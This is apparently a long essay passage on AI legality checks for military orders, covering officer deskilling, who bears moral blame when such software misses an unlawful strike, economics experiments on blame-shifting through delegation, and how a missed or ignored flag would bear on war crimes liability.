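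*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that people will remain part of these systems but that their role and agency will probably change. It predicts that war fought this way will be less humane as a result. Even if that forecast is wrong, the point about agency applies to legality checks. The relevant comparison is between two imperfect groups, today's officers and officers who have used the software for ten years.

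AI might also improve officers' judgment. Vallor does not regard deskilling as inevitable. In her 2013 paper, she notes that computers freed many workers from dull tasks for more demanding ones, and she treats the effect of any particular technology as an empirical question. She suggests that AI could alert soldiers to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their habits match norms of honour and restraint. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she calls the possibilities for such "upskilling" rich but largely unrealised, and warns that market and cultural forces do not currently favour them.

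A legality check designed to teach could give officers the feedback they now lack. A well-explained flag might show them why a bridge that was a lawful target yesterday isn't one today, when refugees are crossing it. Officers would probably learn most if they wrote down their own assessment before seeing the software's, because comparing the two would reveal what they had overlooked.

What officers learn from the flags would depend on how accurate the flags are. Officers who see frequent false alarms might conclude that the law is needlessly strict. When the software misses a violation, they learn nothing or come to believe the order was lawful. Mistakes could also spread more widely than they do now. Two military lawyers may misread a rule in different ways and correct each other, but a misreading built into the software would reach every officer who uses it, including those too junior to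 have learned the rule any other way.

Some evidence suggests that experts do not readily defer to AI. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had done the intelligence analysis than when people had. They also cite Whyte's study of cyber conflict, where participants relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was the only basis for a decision. Officers with similar attitudes would keep exercising their own judgment for some time. But these experiments measured first reactions to an unfamiliar tool, whereas deskilling would come from years of using one that had nearly always seemed right.

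An army could tell whether its officers' legal judgment was improving or declining only if it knew how well they judged orders before it introduced the AI check. Surveys that ask troops whether they must disobey an unlawful order would supply part of that baseline, but a soldier can know the duty and still fail to recognise an unlawful order. The army could get a better baseline by giving officers realistic orders, some with hidden violations, and recording what they noticed and whether they objected. It would have to do this before introducing the software, because a few years later it might have no comparable officers who had learned without it.

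## Who is blamed when the check misses an unlawful order

Suppose a colonel orders a strike on a warehouse that her staff describe as an ammunition store. The legality check raises no flag, and the strike kills 14 civilians sheltering inside. An inquiry finds that the enemy had moved the ammunition out three weeks earlier, and the target file held a day-old drone photograph of families carrying bedding into the building. The software checked only the text of the order. The colonel had time to look at the photograph but never opened it. She failed to take a feasible precaution, so the order was unlawful.

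People could blame the software, the company that built it, the headquarters that told units to use it, or the colonel. The blame at issue here is moral. (A war crimes court would apply its own tests, and a colonel who wanted the software's result as cover would be a different case.)

Devitt (2022) examines responsibility for civilian deaths when people work with AI, and argues that a person is blameworthy only if they contributed significantly to the harm and acted wrongly. Acting wrongly includes intending the harm, foreseeing it and doing nothing, or never considering a harm that was probable. The person must also have understood the situation and been free and able to act differently. Being badly informed is an excuse, unless they kept themselves uninformed. The colonel seems to fall under that exception, because the photograph was in her file.

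### The machine and the responsibility gap

The software helped to cause the deaths, since a flag might have led the colonel to look again. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. More active assistants received more credit than blame. But blaming the warehouse software would achieve little, because it cannot feel guilt or answer the families, and the army can only repair it or stop using it.

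If the machine cannot be blamed, perhaps nobody can. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* cites Matthias (2004) and Sparrow (2007) for the view that such gaps are unavoidable in principle when machines kill without human involvement. Someone could try to extend this view to the warehouse by arguing that nobody is to blame, because the software is not a person, the developers could not foresee this particular order, headquarters had approved a product that passed its tests, and the colonel could not see how the software worked.

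The last step fails because the colonel could open a photograph without understanding the software. Gaps in responsibility should be rare when an order is unlawful because someone neglected a precaution. Such an order is unlawful only if someone skipped a feasible precaution, so somebody could have acted differently. If no photograph had existed and every available source had confirmed the ammunition, the order would probably have been lawful, even though the deaths would have been just as terrible.

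A more realistic difficulty is that several people may each be partly responsible. Perhaps an analyst saw the photograph and assumed the software would compare it with the order, while the colonel assumed the analyst would mention anything odd. Each made a small mistake, and neither mistake seems serious enough to justify blaming one person for 14 deaths.

Time pressure can also leave a person in charge without any real control. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She is formally responsible for every shot but has no time to judge any of them. He thinks it would be exploitative for the armed forces to hold her liable for the mistakes. If headquarters had given the colonel 20 seconds for each order, she might not have had time to open the photograph, but whoever set that limit would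 still be responsible.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military ethics, concludes that institutions, rather than AI by itself, create accountability gaps, either deliberately or through negligence. This conclusion is persuasive for legality checks, which leave a human decision in place, but less obviously true of a weapon that picks its own targets.

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may want someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap* and worries that it will encourage scapegoating. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) gives a possible example. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

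### What developers take on

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for computer failures, and Devitt thinks they still apply. Many people work on a system, everyone expects software to have bugs, users blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. The warehouse software's developer could appeal to all four.

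None of them would excuse a company that knew its product ignored photographs and let the army believe otherwise. A company that never tested whether officers understood this limit would be negligent. But if it had stated the limit plainly in training and on the screen, not just deep in a manual, much of the blame would shift to the people who disregarded it.

A developer who builds in a legality check takes on more responsibility than one who sells maps or message software, because the developer is inviting officers to rely on the check to assess whether an attack is lawful. Officers may use a map in an unlawful attack, but the map is not sold for that purpose. The developer of a legality check also makes decisions that affect who dies, such as which violations the software is built to detect and what appears on the screen when it finds none.

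The least visible of these decisions is how many false alarms to tolerate. In the earlier invented example, a stricter setting made flags more believable but missed four times as many violations. Uber faced a similar choice with its test cars. By Devitt's account, it made the safety system less sensitive because frequent alarms distracted the test drivers, who had stopped believing them. The car that hit Herzberg sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. For a legality check, the person choosing the setting might be an engineer who has never met a commander. Reducing false alarms can be sensible, but whoever makes that choice should be able to justify the extra misses.

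The company still cannot answer for everything, because it may never see the classified orders its software reviews and cannot tell when a staff officer has described a shelter as an ammunition store. It can fairly be held responsible for whether the software detects what the company claims, and for warning customers when it learns of a new weakness. It would not normally be to blame for a particular strike if the deciding fact never reached the software and the company had been honest about what the software could read.

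Devitt examined a promotional video for Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets military staff query language models and plan operations with them. Palantir advertises "industry leading guardrails" and a secure record of what people and software do, and describes these features as crucial for reducing legal and ethical risks. Devitt notes that the company ultimately puts responsibility for decisions on the people using the platform, and that its public material doesn't explain how they could verify the models' output. A company that sells this kind of reassurance has less right to blame the customer alone for relying on it.

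Blaming developers too readily might discourage them from building legality checks at all. A company whose targeting software had no such check could never be blamed for missing a flag, even though more civilians might die. Fair criticism would also have to include companies that could have built a useful check but chose not to. Filler similarly argues that commanders do not stay innocent by refusing a well-constrained AI tool that would have spared civilians.

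### Blame for those who fielded the check

Simpson argues that military AI should shift blame from commanders to the people and institutions that authorise the systems and regulate their use. He begins with the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move later proved crucial to its victory.

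An AI might give a commander a strange plan. By ordinary military principles, she should reject it, but the system's whole advantage may lie in plans of that kind. She can judge the plan only by how reliable the system has been in general, and establishing that is mainly the job of those who tested and approved it. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses such a system as directed is not to blame for bad results, whether the recommendation was ordinary or surprising. He adds that she would deserve no praise for good results either.

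How much blame the colonel deserves would then depend largely on her instructions from headquarters. If headquarters had told units that an unflagged order needed no further review, headquarters would deserve most of the blame. If it had told them that the software read only text and that they must verify the target themselves, she would not have used the check as directed, and Simpson's argument would not protect her.

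His argument also applies less well to a legality check than to a planning system, because anyone could see why families with bedding were a reason to stop, while nobody could tell at the time why AlphaGo's move was good. If commanders came to believe that using an approved system absolved them, they would expect to bear a smaller share of the loss (*b* in the earlier model).

Simpson thinks that someone is always responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon, but that there may be nobody to blame if its use was justified overall. That requires the weapon to put civilians at less risk than an army without it would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. A legality check would fail this standard in the earlier invented case, where it saved officers effort but let more violations through. Headquarters would also be at fault if it had tested only the software and so never learned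 that officers were checking less.

The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt uses, gives a broader reason to place blame at higher levels. She argues that many civilian deaths result predictably from rules of engagement, standard procedures and training, and that military organisations should bear moral responsibility for them. Armies tend to explain such deaths as accidents or as the acts of a few bad soldiers. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt and so cannot be a moral agent. But that objection does not apply to the individuals who approved the software, cut the number of lawyers or set the time allowed for each order.

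### The officer as moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may move down to the person closest to the event. Elish (2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The person protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

Devitt describes good soldiers as "cooked" when their employer puts them where they can hardly act well, and they then take the blame or suffer lasting guilt. Her main example is the driver in the Uber crash, who was looking at her phone. A year earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, so the driver had nobody to talk to and nobody else to watch the road. By then the car rarely made mistakes. Attention drifts during such work, as researchers have known since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed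 more signals the longer they watched. By Devitt's account, the legal case ended with Uber not liable and the driver solely to blame.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to removal from command. Devitt objects that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack. However, those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, so blame was not limited to the lowest ranks.

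Filler defends the opposite principle, that commanders are already responsible for any task they delegate, whether to a subordinate or a machine. In his example, a captain is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another, and the US Navy still relieves her of command. He thinks trusting an algorithm without question is ethically the same as ordering artillery fire based on an unverified report.

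That comparison seems right for the colonel as first described, since she had time and the photograph was in her file. The ship example supports a different conclusion. A navy may remove a captain who did nothing wicked, because it has lost confidence in her or because strict rules keep other captains alert. The army could likewise make the colonel answer for every order she signs, however good her excuse. Whether and how much she deserves moral blame would still depend on what she could reasonably have done.

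The case is harder to judge if headquarters sends the colonel 40 orders a night, has reassigned her lawyer, and has praised her unit for its speed, and if the check has appeared reliable for a year. Many careful people would probably have missed the photograph too, just as the medical students usually missed unsafe prescriptions that their software had not flagged. This reduces her blame but doesn't remove it, because she knew lives depended on each signature and could have objected to the workload. The same facts increase the blame on headquarters, which could have predicted the result.

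The colonel may also judge herself more harshly than the inquiry does. Devitt warns that people who work within complex targeting systems can feel more responsible than their part in events justifies. This is one form of *moral injury*, the psychological harm soldiers suffer when they feel their service has compromised them ethically. An officer who sincerely relied on the check could suffer it even if everyone else blamed the software.

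### Whether handing over a decision buys leniency

Economists have used games to test whether people escape blame by delegating a decision. Players who lose money because of the decision can punish those involved.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put Swiss students in groups of four to divide 20 points. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also pass the decision to the second player, who would also gain from the unfair split. One of the two losers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In another version, the first player could pass the decision to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

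Feier and colleagues tested whether it matters if the delegate is a machine. Their 149 participants in Germany each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's bonus would depend on those answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person for about half of the participants, and an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as people did for the rest. The stranger could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to 40 units.

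| Bad outcome | Person decided or did the work | Person handed it over |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair split, human delegate (average penalty) | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| Unfair split, die (average penalty) | 4.64 | 2.98 |
| Wrong answer, human delegate (average reward) | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Wrong answer, algorithm (average reward) | 8.53 | 12.96 |

In the first experiment, delegating to a person cut the penalty by about 69%, and most of the punishment fell on the delegate. Using the die cut the penalty by about 36%. First players responded to this incentive, with 17% delegating when nobody could punish them and 56% when others could. When groups played ten rounds, the penalties stayed much the same and delegation became more common.

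The second experiment gives much weaker evidence. People who had delegated to the algorithm received significantly more after a failure than people whose own work had failed (p = 0.041), while those who had delegated to a person did not (p = 0.559). But a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of whether they do. The average participant received a reward even after a failure, so "avoiding punishment" here means getting a slightly larger bonus. Participants did not exploit the effect either. Fifty-six per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference well within chance.

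The experiments also differ in how much punishment fell on human delegates, who took most of it in Bartling and Fischbacher's study and almost none in Feier's. A likely reason is that delegates in the first study chose to be selfish, while those in the second got a puzzle wrong. A legality check that misses a violation is more like Feier's delegates, because it makes an error and gains nothing from it. This suggests the colonel would get less sympathy than Bartling and Fischbacher's results imply.

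Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that can be applied to her case. It gives each person a share according to how much his or her action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose the chance that the unlawful strike would go ahead was 5% before the colonel signed the order. If the check catches a share *m* of such violations, her signature raises that chance to 1 − *m*, and the missing flag raises it to 100%. If observers treat the check as a person, her share is

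(1 − m − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05)

She bears 58% of the responsibility when *m* is 0.4, but only 5% when *m* is 0.9. An observer who reasoned this way would blame an officer less for relying on better software. In the earlier model, raising *m* and lowering *b* were separate reasons for an officer to look less, but on this measure a better check would both raise *m* and lower *b*.

If observers treat the check as a die, the measure assigns all the responsibility to the colonel whatever the value of *m*, because a die cannot be responsible. Real players were more lenient, and reduced the penalty by about a third for those who used the die. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) reports that dictators escaped some punishment even when they delegated to a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary took extra blame for making that choice, but not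 for starting a random draw. Software that appears to weigh an order might therefore take more of the blame than software that visibly looks up coordinates on a list.

Using an intermediary can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. In an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, whatever the outcome. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) describe that result in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* and report their own experiment, in which two players could take money from a third only if both chose to. Players felt no less responsible or guilty when a computer replaced the other decision-maker. The finding isn't secure, since an earlier version of the paper (Strobel and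 Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility.

In all these experiments, someone else made or shared in the decision, whereas a legality check only advises. The closest match is a preregistered experiment by Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*. Evaluators could punish real people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. They punished selfish behaviour more leniently if the adviser had encouraged it, and more harshly if the adviser had urged generosity. Punishment did not differ between human and AI advisers, but evaluators saw selfish people as more responsible when those people had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's.

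If inquiries judge as those evaluators did, the colonel would receive some leniency because of the missing flag, provided that people read it as advice to go ahead. She would have received about as much if a human lawyer had approved the order. If she had overridden a flag and killed the same 14 people, she could expect harsher treatment than if her unit had no legality check. An officer who understood this would have good reason to cancel flagged orders, including lawful ones, and less reason to open the photographs attached to unflagged orders.

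## What a missed or ignored warning means in a war crimes trial

Players in the delegation games could punish as much or as little as they liked, but a criminal court has to decide whether the accused committed a defined crime with the required state of mind, and whether any defence applies. A legality check would leave a dated record of the results it gave an officer, so it would matter at trial mainly as evidence of what the officer knew.

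No court appears to have ruled on what a record of a missed or ignored AI warning proves. The existing rules all predate AI legality checks, and how they would apply is debatable.

An unlawful order is also not always a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Negligence is usually not enough, as Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. A commander who carelessly skips a feasible precaution breaks Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and her army may discipline her, but that breach alone is not a crime that the ICC could try.

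### What the law requires people to know

Article 33 of the Rome Statute deals with people who commit a crime on the orders of a government or a superior. The order excuses them only if they had a legal duty to obey it, did not know that it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. (The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the text in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*.)

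The article was a compromise. Some delegations wanted no such defence. That view began with the Nuremberg tribunal, and the jurist Yoram Dinstein held it until his death, according to Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Other delegations, chiefly the United States, wanted to protect soldiers who cannot easily judge an order in the confusion of war, as Fin-Jasper Langmack explains in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

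In American courts-martial, Rule 916(d) makes obedience to orders a defence to any offence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known (The Orders Project, *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel*, 2025). The defence matters only when the order was unlawful, because a lawful order justifies the act whatever the soldier believed. The US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces drew this distinction in *United States v. Smith*, the case of an army dog handler.

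Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a pilot who bombs a school because he thinks it is a barracks has made a mistake of fact, which excuses him if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. If he knows it is a school but thinks the law allows him to bomb it, he has made a mistake of law. Not knowing that an act is a crime is no excuse, so a mistake of law can excuse him only if it removes the required state of mind or if Article 33, on superior orders, applies. *Obeying Restraints* (2016) accordingly describes superior orders as a specialised form of mistake of law. *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that guide soldiers into crime from orders that coerce them into it. A legality check would mainly strengthen the guidance, because a soldier who sees no flag has one more reason to believe the superior.

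Under *command responsibility*, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I word the knowledge requirement differently.

| Person on trial | Rule | Knowledge that can make the person liable |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate who obeyed an unlawful order | Rome Statute, Article 33 | Knew the order was unlawful, or it was manifestly unlawful |
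| Subordinate before an American court-martial | Rule 916(d) | Knew, or a person of ordinary sense would have known |
| Military commander, for subordinates' crimes | Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Superior, for subordinates' breaches | Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion |
| Civilian superior, for subordinates' crimes | Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

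Article 87 of the protocol adds that commanders must prevent breaches by people under their control and act against those who commit them. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Both articles help a court decide what a competent commander would have done, though neither defines a crime.

### A subordinate obeys after the check raises no flag

Suppose the colonel's order to strike the warehouse reaches a captain, who runs it through his own unit's check, gets no flag and carries it out. The record proves that the software did not warn him, but he may still have known that the order was unlawful. If he had watched on a drone feed as families walked into the building, the lack of a flag would do little for his defense.

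The software's silence would also do little to show that an order was not manifestly unlawful, because that depends on how the order would look to a person of ordinary sense. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful whether or not software objects. A defence lawyer could argue that the court should imagine an ordinary person in the captain's position, with approved software that had found nothing wrong. This argument is stronger for orders whose illegality is not obvious. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto similarly argues that a legal justification gives a presidential order a "gloss of lawfulness" that officers find difficult to see through.

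Silence therefore helps the defence most where the illegality is not manifest, but in those cases a subordinate is already well protected. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, subordinates do not have to screen orders for questionable points of law and may generally presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The captain could have relied on this presumption without any software. The record adds some evidence that he took the question seriously. That could matter in Australia, where a defendant must point to evidence for each condition of the superior-orders defence to a war crime, according to the statute in CJAD's legal database entry *Manifestly unlawful order*.

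Australia's military discipline law is harder on a careless subordinate. Its superior orders defence fails if the soldier could reasonably have been expected to know that the order was unlawful. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that military personnel should verify what an autonomous system tells them as far as possible, and that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. His reasoning also applies to legality checks, though he does not write about them. If the photograph of the families was in the file the captain received, and he had time to open it, a court could find that he should have known the order was unlawful.

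The captain's staff may have less protection than he does. The ICC first considered Article 33 in 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu. In three pages of an 822-page judgment, the trial chamber held that the defence covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who assist. On this reading, the defence would not cover a sergeant who compiled the target file on orders, even though he might know less about the attack than the captain. Langmack thinks the chamber misread the word "commit". The Rome Statute's rule on arrest warrants uses the same word, and presumably the court can still arrest accomplices. Even without Article 33, the sergeant could argue that he did not know he was assisting a crime.

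### A subordinate obeys despite a flag

If the check flags the order, the captain cannot claim that he had no warning. But being warned that an order may be unlawful is not the same as knowing that it is. In the earlier invented example, only 9 of 209 flags were correct. A captain who had looked into 50 flags and found nothing wrong could honestly believe that the next one was false too. His lawyer would want the unit's record of false alarms in evidence.

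Much would depend on what the flag contained. The captain learns almost nothing from "Possible proportionality concern." A message that the coordinates match a working hospital gives him a fact he can verify, and it looks much more like the specific knowledge that ends the American presumption of lawfulness. It could also make the order manifestly unlawful to him, because a person of ordinary sense would recognise that an order to bomb a hospital full of patients is unlawful but could not tell that from a grid reference alone. A detailed flag could therefore defeat two conditions of the Article 33 defence.

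A flag that states only a legal conclusion is harder to use against a junior soldier. The *Law of War Manual* limits subordinates' duty to refuse orders when they are not competent to judge whether someone has broken a rule. A corporal who cannot tell whether 12 expected civilian deaths would be excessive is no better able to tell after software flags them as possibly excessive.

Refusing a flagged order is also risky, because the flag may be mistaken and the order lawful. In wartime, American law allows a death sentence for wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command. A military judge ordinarily decides whether the order was lawful, and may disagree with the software. The captain's safest course is usually to report the flag and ask about it before acting. Walker-Munro describes a similar duty in Australia to seek clarification of ambiguous orders. If the colonel replies that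 a lawyer has reviewed the flag and found it mistaken, the captain has a better reason to believe that the order is lawful, and the colonel can no longer deny that she knew about the flag.

### A commander issues an order after the check raises no flag

The colonel can plead superior orders only if she was passing on someone else's order. She would probably argue instead that she believed the warehouse held ammunition. If the charge is intentionally attacking civilians, this is a mistake of fact, and Article 32 does not expressly require such a mistake to be reasonable. The lack of a flag supports her claim that she sincerely believed this. In the earlier example, the ICC would probably acquit her of that charge, even though she never opened the photograph.

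An American court-martial could be stricter. For offences that require only general intent, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it was reasonable as well as honest, and the court can also convict an officer of dereliction of duty through neglect. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that liability for relying on an AI recommendation may depend on whether the reliance was justified given the system's known limitations. If the colonel had been taught that the software read only the text of an order, its failure to mention a photograph gave her no reason to think the building was empty.

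Under this standard, the more honestly an army measures a check's failures and reports them to its officers, the easier it becomes to convict an officer who relied on the check. Officers may then prefer not to know how often it fails. Scharf and Bazzy see the same problem in traditional fault-based rules, which they think encourage developers and operators to avoid learning how their systems work.

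Earlier failures also affect what a commander can reasonably trust. In Articles of War's *Responsible AI Symposium*, law professor Chris Jenks discusses a commander whose AI-enabled weapon has mistaken a school for an enemy command post. If the commander knows about the mistake and sends the weapon out again, a second mistake is reasonably foreseeable, and the commander may be criminally liable for it. Similarly, once the colonel learns that the legality check missed a school last week, she has less excuse for trusting it on a similar target.

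The lack of a warning helps a commander most when the dispute is about proportionality. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which judges use to interpret the statute, requires the accused to have made that value judgment, based on the information available at the time. The colonel could say that she weighed the deaths against the advantage and thought them acceptable, and that software designed to flag unlawful orders had not flagged this one. Competent lawyers often disagree about such cases, so a court would find her claim hard to disprove. The claim would be much weaker if she had never weighed anything and had only waited for a flag.

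### A commander overrides a flag

An overridden flag could be a prosecutor's best evidence of what a commander knew. Courts usually have to infer this from the commander's rank, location and the reports they received. A legality check's log might show the warning itself and when the commander opened and dismissed it. If a colonel read and dismissed a flag describing families carrying bedding into a warehouse, she could no longer claim she thought the building was empty of civilians. She could still argue that it also held ammunition, and the court would then have to decide whether the expected civilian deaths were clearly excessive.

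Commanders already receive such warnings from people. Scharf and Bazzy discuss an Israeli strike in late 2023 that killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and more than 125 civilians. According to the press reports they cite, the military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings to be sure of killing him. Those warnings would be strong evidence that whoever approved the strike expected heavy civilian losses, but they would not settle whether the losses were excessive compared with the advantage of killing Biari. A software flag would have the same limit, since it could prove that a commander had read an assessment but not that she agreed with it.

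Overriding a flag does not prove guilt, because the flag may be wrong. The colonel may have newer intelligence, or her lawyer may have explained why the rule does not apply. A short note of her reasons, written at the time, would probably be her best defence. Her duty to respond continues after she signs the order. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a flag arrives after the aircraft have taken off, she may still have to call them back.

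Flags could also expose people who never approved the order to liability. Suppose the system sends copies to the colonel's general. Under command responsibility, he may be liable for her crime if he knew or should have known of it and did nothing. In 2001, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Čelebići* case that information need only have been available to a superior, even if he never read it. An unopened flag in the general's inbox might be enough if its contents called for further inquiry, although he could argue that he received 300 flags that week. Superiors must also see that crimes are punished, so the general has to act even if he learns only after the strike that the colonel overrode a well-founded flag.

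The general can be liable only if someone under his command committed a crime. If the colonel was careless but committed no crime, the general cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one, however many flags he ignored.

The rule for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, is narrower. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who opens a flag and dismisses it has consciously disregarded information, but it is doubtful that the flag clearly indicated a crime if most flags are false.

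### Relying on a human lawyer's approval

Courts have more experience with officers who relied on human legal advice, which gives limited protection. Under the American rules, a mistake of law is ordinarily not a defence. According to the official commentary, someone who relied on a decision or pronouncement by an authorised public official or agency may have a defence, but a lawyer's advice that conduct is legal is not a defence by itself.

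Captain Rogelio Maynulet, who shot a badly wounded Iraqi man in 2004, tried to use this exception. According to C.A.A.F.'s *U.S. v. Maynulet* (2010), his counsel argued that he had mistakenly believed he was acting in line with the legal training he received before deployment. The trial judge refused to put the defence to the panel, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. A legality check's result would be closer to official approval than general training is, because it concerns a particular order. But the absence of a flag contains no statement about the law, which general training at least provides.

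The best-known American case of reliance on lawyers is the interrogation of terrorism suspects after September 11. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the White House in a memo that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. A separate memo approved waterboarding and other methods for a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The department withdrew the first memo in 2004, but interrogators had already acted on the advice and feared prosecution.

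Congress responded in December 2005 with section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter. It provides a defence for American personnel who detained or interrogated foreigners suspected of terrorism, using practices that the government had officially authorised and determined to be lawful at the time. The defence applies if they did not know the practices were illegal and an ordinary, sensible person would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "should be an important factor, among others" in deciding what such a person would have known. In 2006 Congress extended the protection to conduct since 11 September 2001.

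Congress wrote this law to protect people who had followed official advice, but it does not make that advice a complete defence. A court could still find that anyone of ordinary sense would have known the treatment was unlawful. Official approval can also be withdrawn. In January 2009 President Barack Obama barred interrogators from relying on any interpretation of interrogation law that the Justice Department had issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, unless the attorney general provided further guidance. An army could likewise withdraw a version of its legality check after finding a serious fault, and an officer who knew of the withdrawal could not then claim to have relied on that version in good faith.

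The memos protected interrogators in practice. Attorney General Eric Holder announced in 2009 that the Justice Department would not prosecute people who had acted in good faith and within the memos' legal advice. A later criminal investigation of interrogations that may have gone beyond that advice ended in 2012 without charges.

### Whether software could count as counsel

Section 1004 applies only to detention and interrogation, so it would not cover a missile strike. But a defence lawyer could argue by analogy that a court should give an officer credit for consulting approved software. A good system might be more reliable on the treaties than a tired junior lawyer, and an officer who uses it voluntarily has shown some concern for the law. If courts ignored the result altogether, officers might have less reason to run the check.

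The argument for treating software as counsel is still weak. A lawyer who approves an order has given an opinion, but software that raises no flag may only have failed to find a problem. American courts generally credit reliance on counsel only when the client disclosed all the important facts. A lawyer can ask what is missing from a target file, while simple software accepts whatever the staff typed. A language model could ask too, but only if it detected that something was missing. A lawyer also has professional duties, can be disciplined for breaking them, and can testify about what the client said. The legal advisers that Article 82 requires are plainly meant to be people, so an army that replaced its lawyers with software would struggle to show that it was complying.

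A subordinate might do better to argue that he relied on headquarters. If headquarters had announced that any order the software did not flag was lawful, a captain who believed this would be relying on an official statement. American law treats such reliance more favourably than reliance on a lawyer's advice. The argument would be much weaker for a colonel who knew what the software could not read, and it would not help the officials who made the announcement.

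Software does not have to count as counsel to matter at trial. Since section 1004 makes a lawyer's advice one factor "among others", a court applying the same approach could treat the lack of a flag as one of the circumstances that shaped what the officer believed. How much it counted would depend on what the officer had told the system and on what he or she knew about its limits. (Armed forces could also adopt rules denying the result any legal effect.)

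### Proposals to treat AI as a subordinate or accomplice

Some scholars think the present rules will let too many people escape liability when AI helps select targets. One proposal is *strict liability*, which would allow convictions without proof of a guilty state of mind. Scharf and Bazzy reject it as a poor fit for serious international crimes and want courts to adapt command responsibility and the law on accomplices instead.

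One proposal would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly designed and tested, supervise it, and intervene when it went wrong. They would be liable for unlawful attacks that they should have known it would cause. Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too, because they influence what the system recommends. For legality checks, the most useful part of the proposal is that commanders may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. The lack of a flag would then carry no more weight than a staff officer's assurance that a target was clear, and a commander would have to question either one if other information cast doubt on it.

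The rest of the analogy is difficult to apply. A commander is responsible for crimes that subordinates commit, but software cannot commit a crime because it has no intent, as Scharf and Bazzy accept. A legality check resembles a subordinate who commits crimes even less than targeting software does, because it does not propose attacks. Calling a programmer a commander also stretches the requirement of effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Few programmers can stop a strike or discipline the officer who ordered it.

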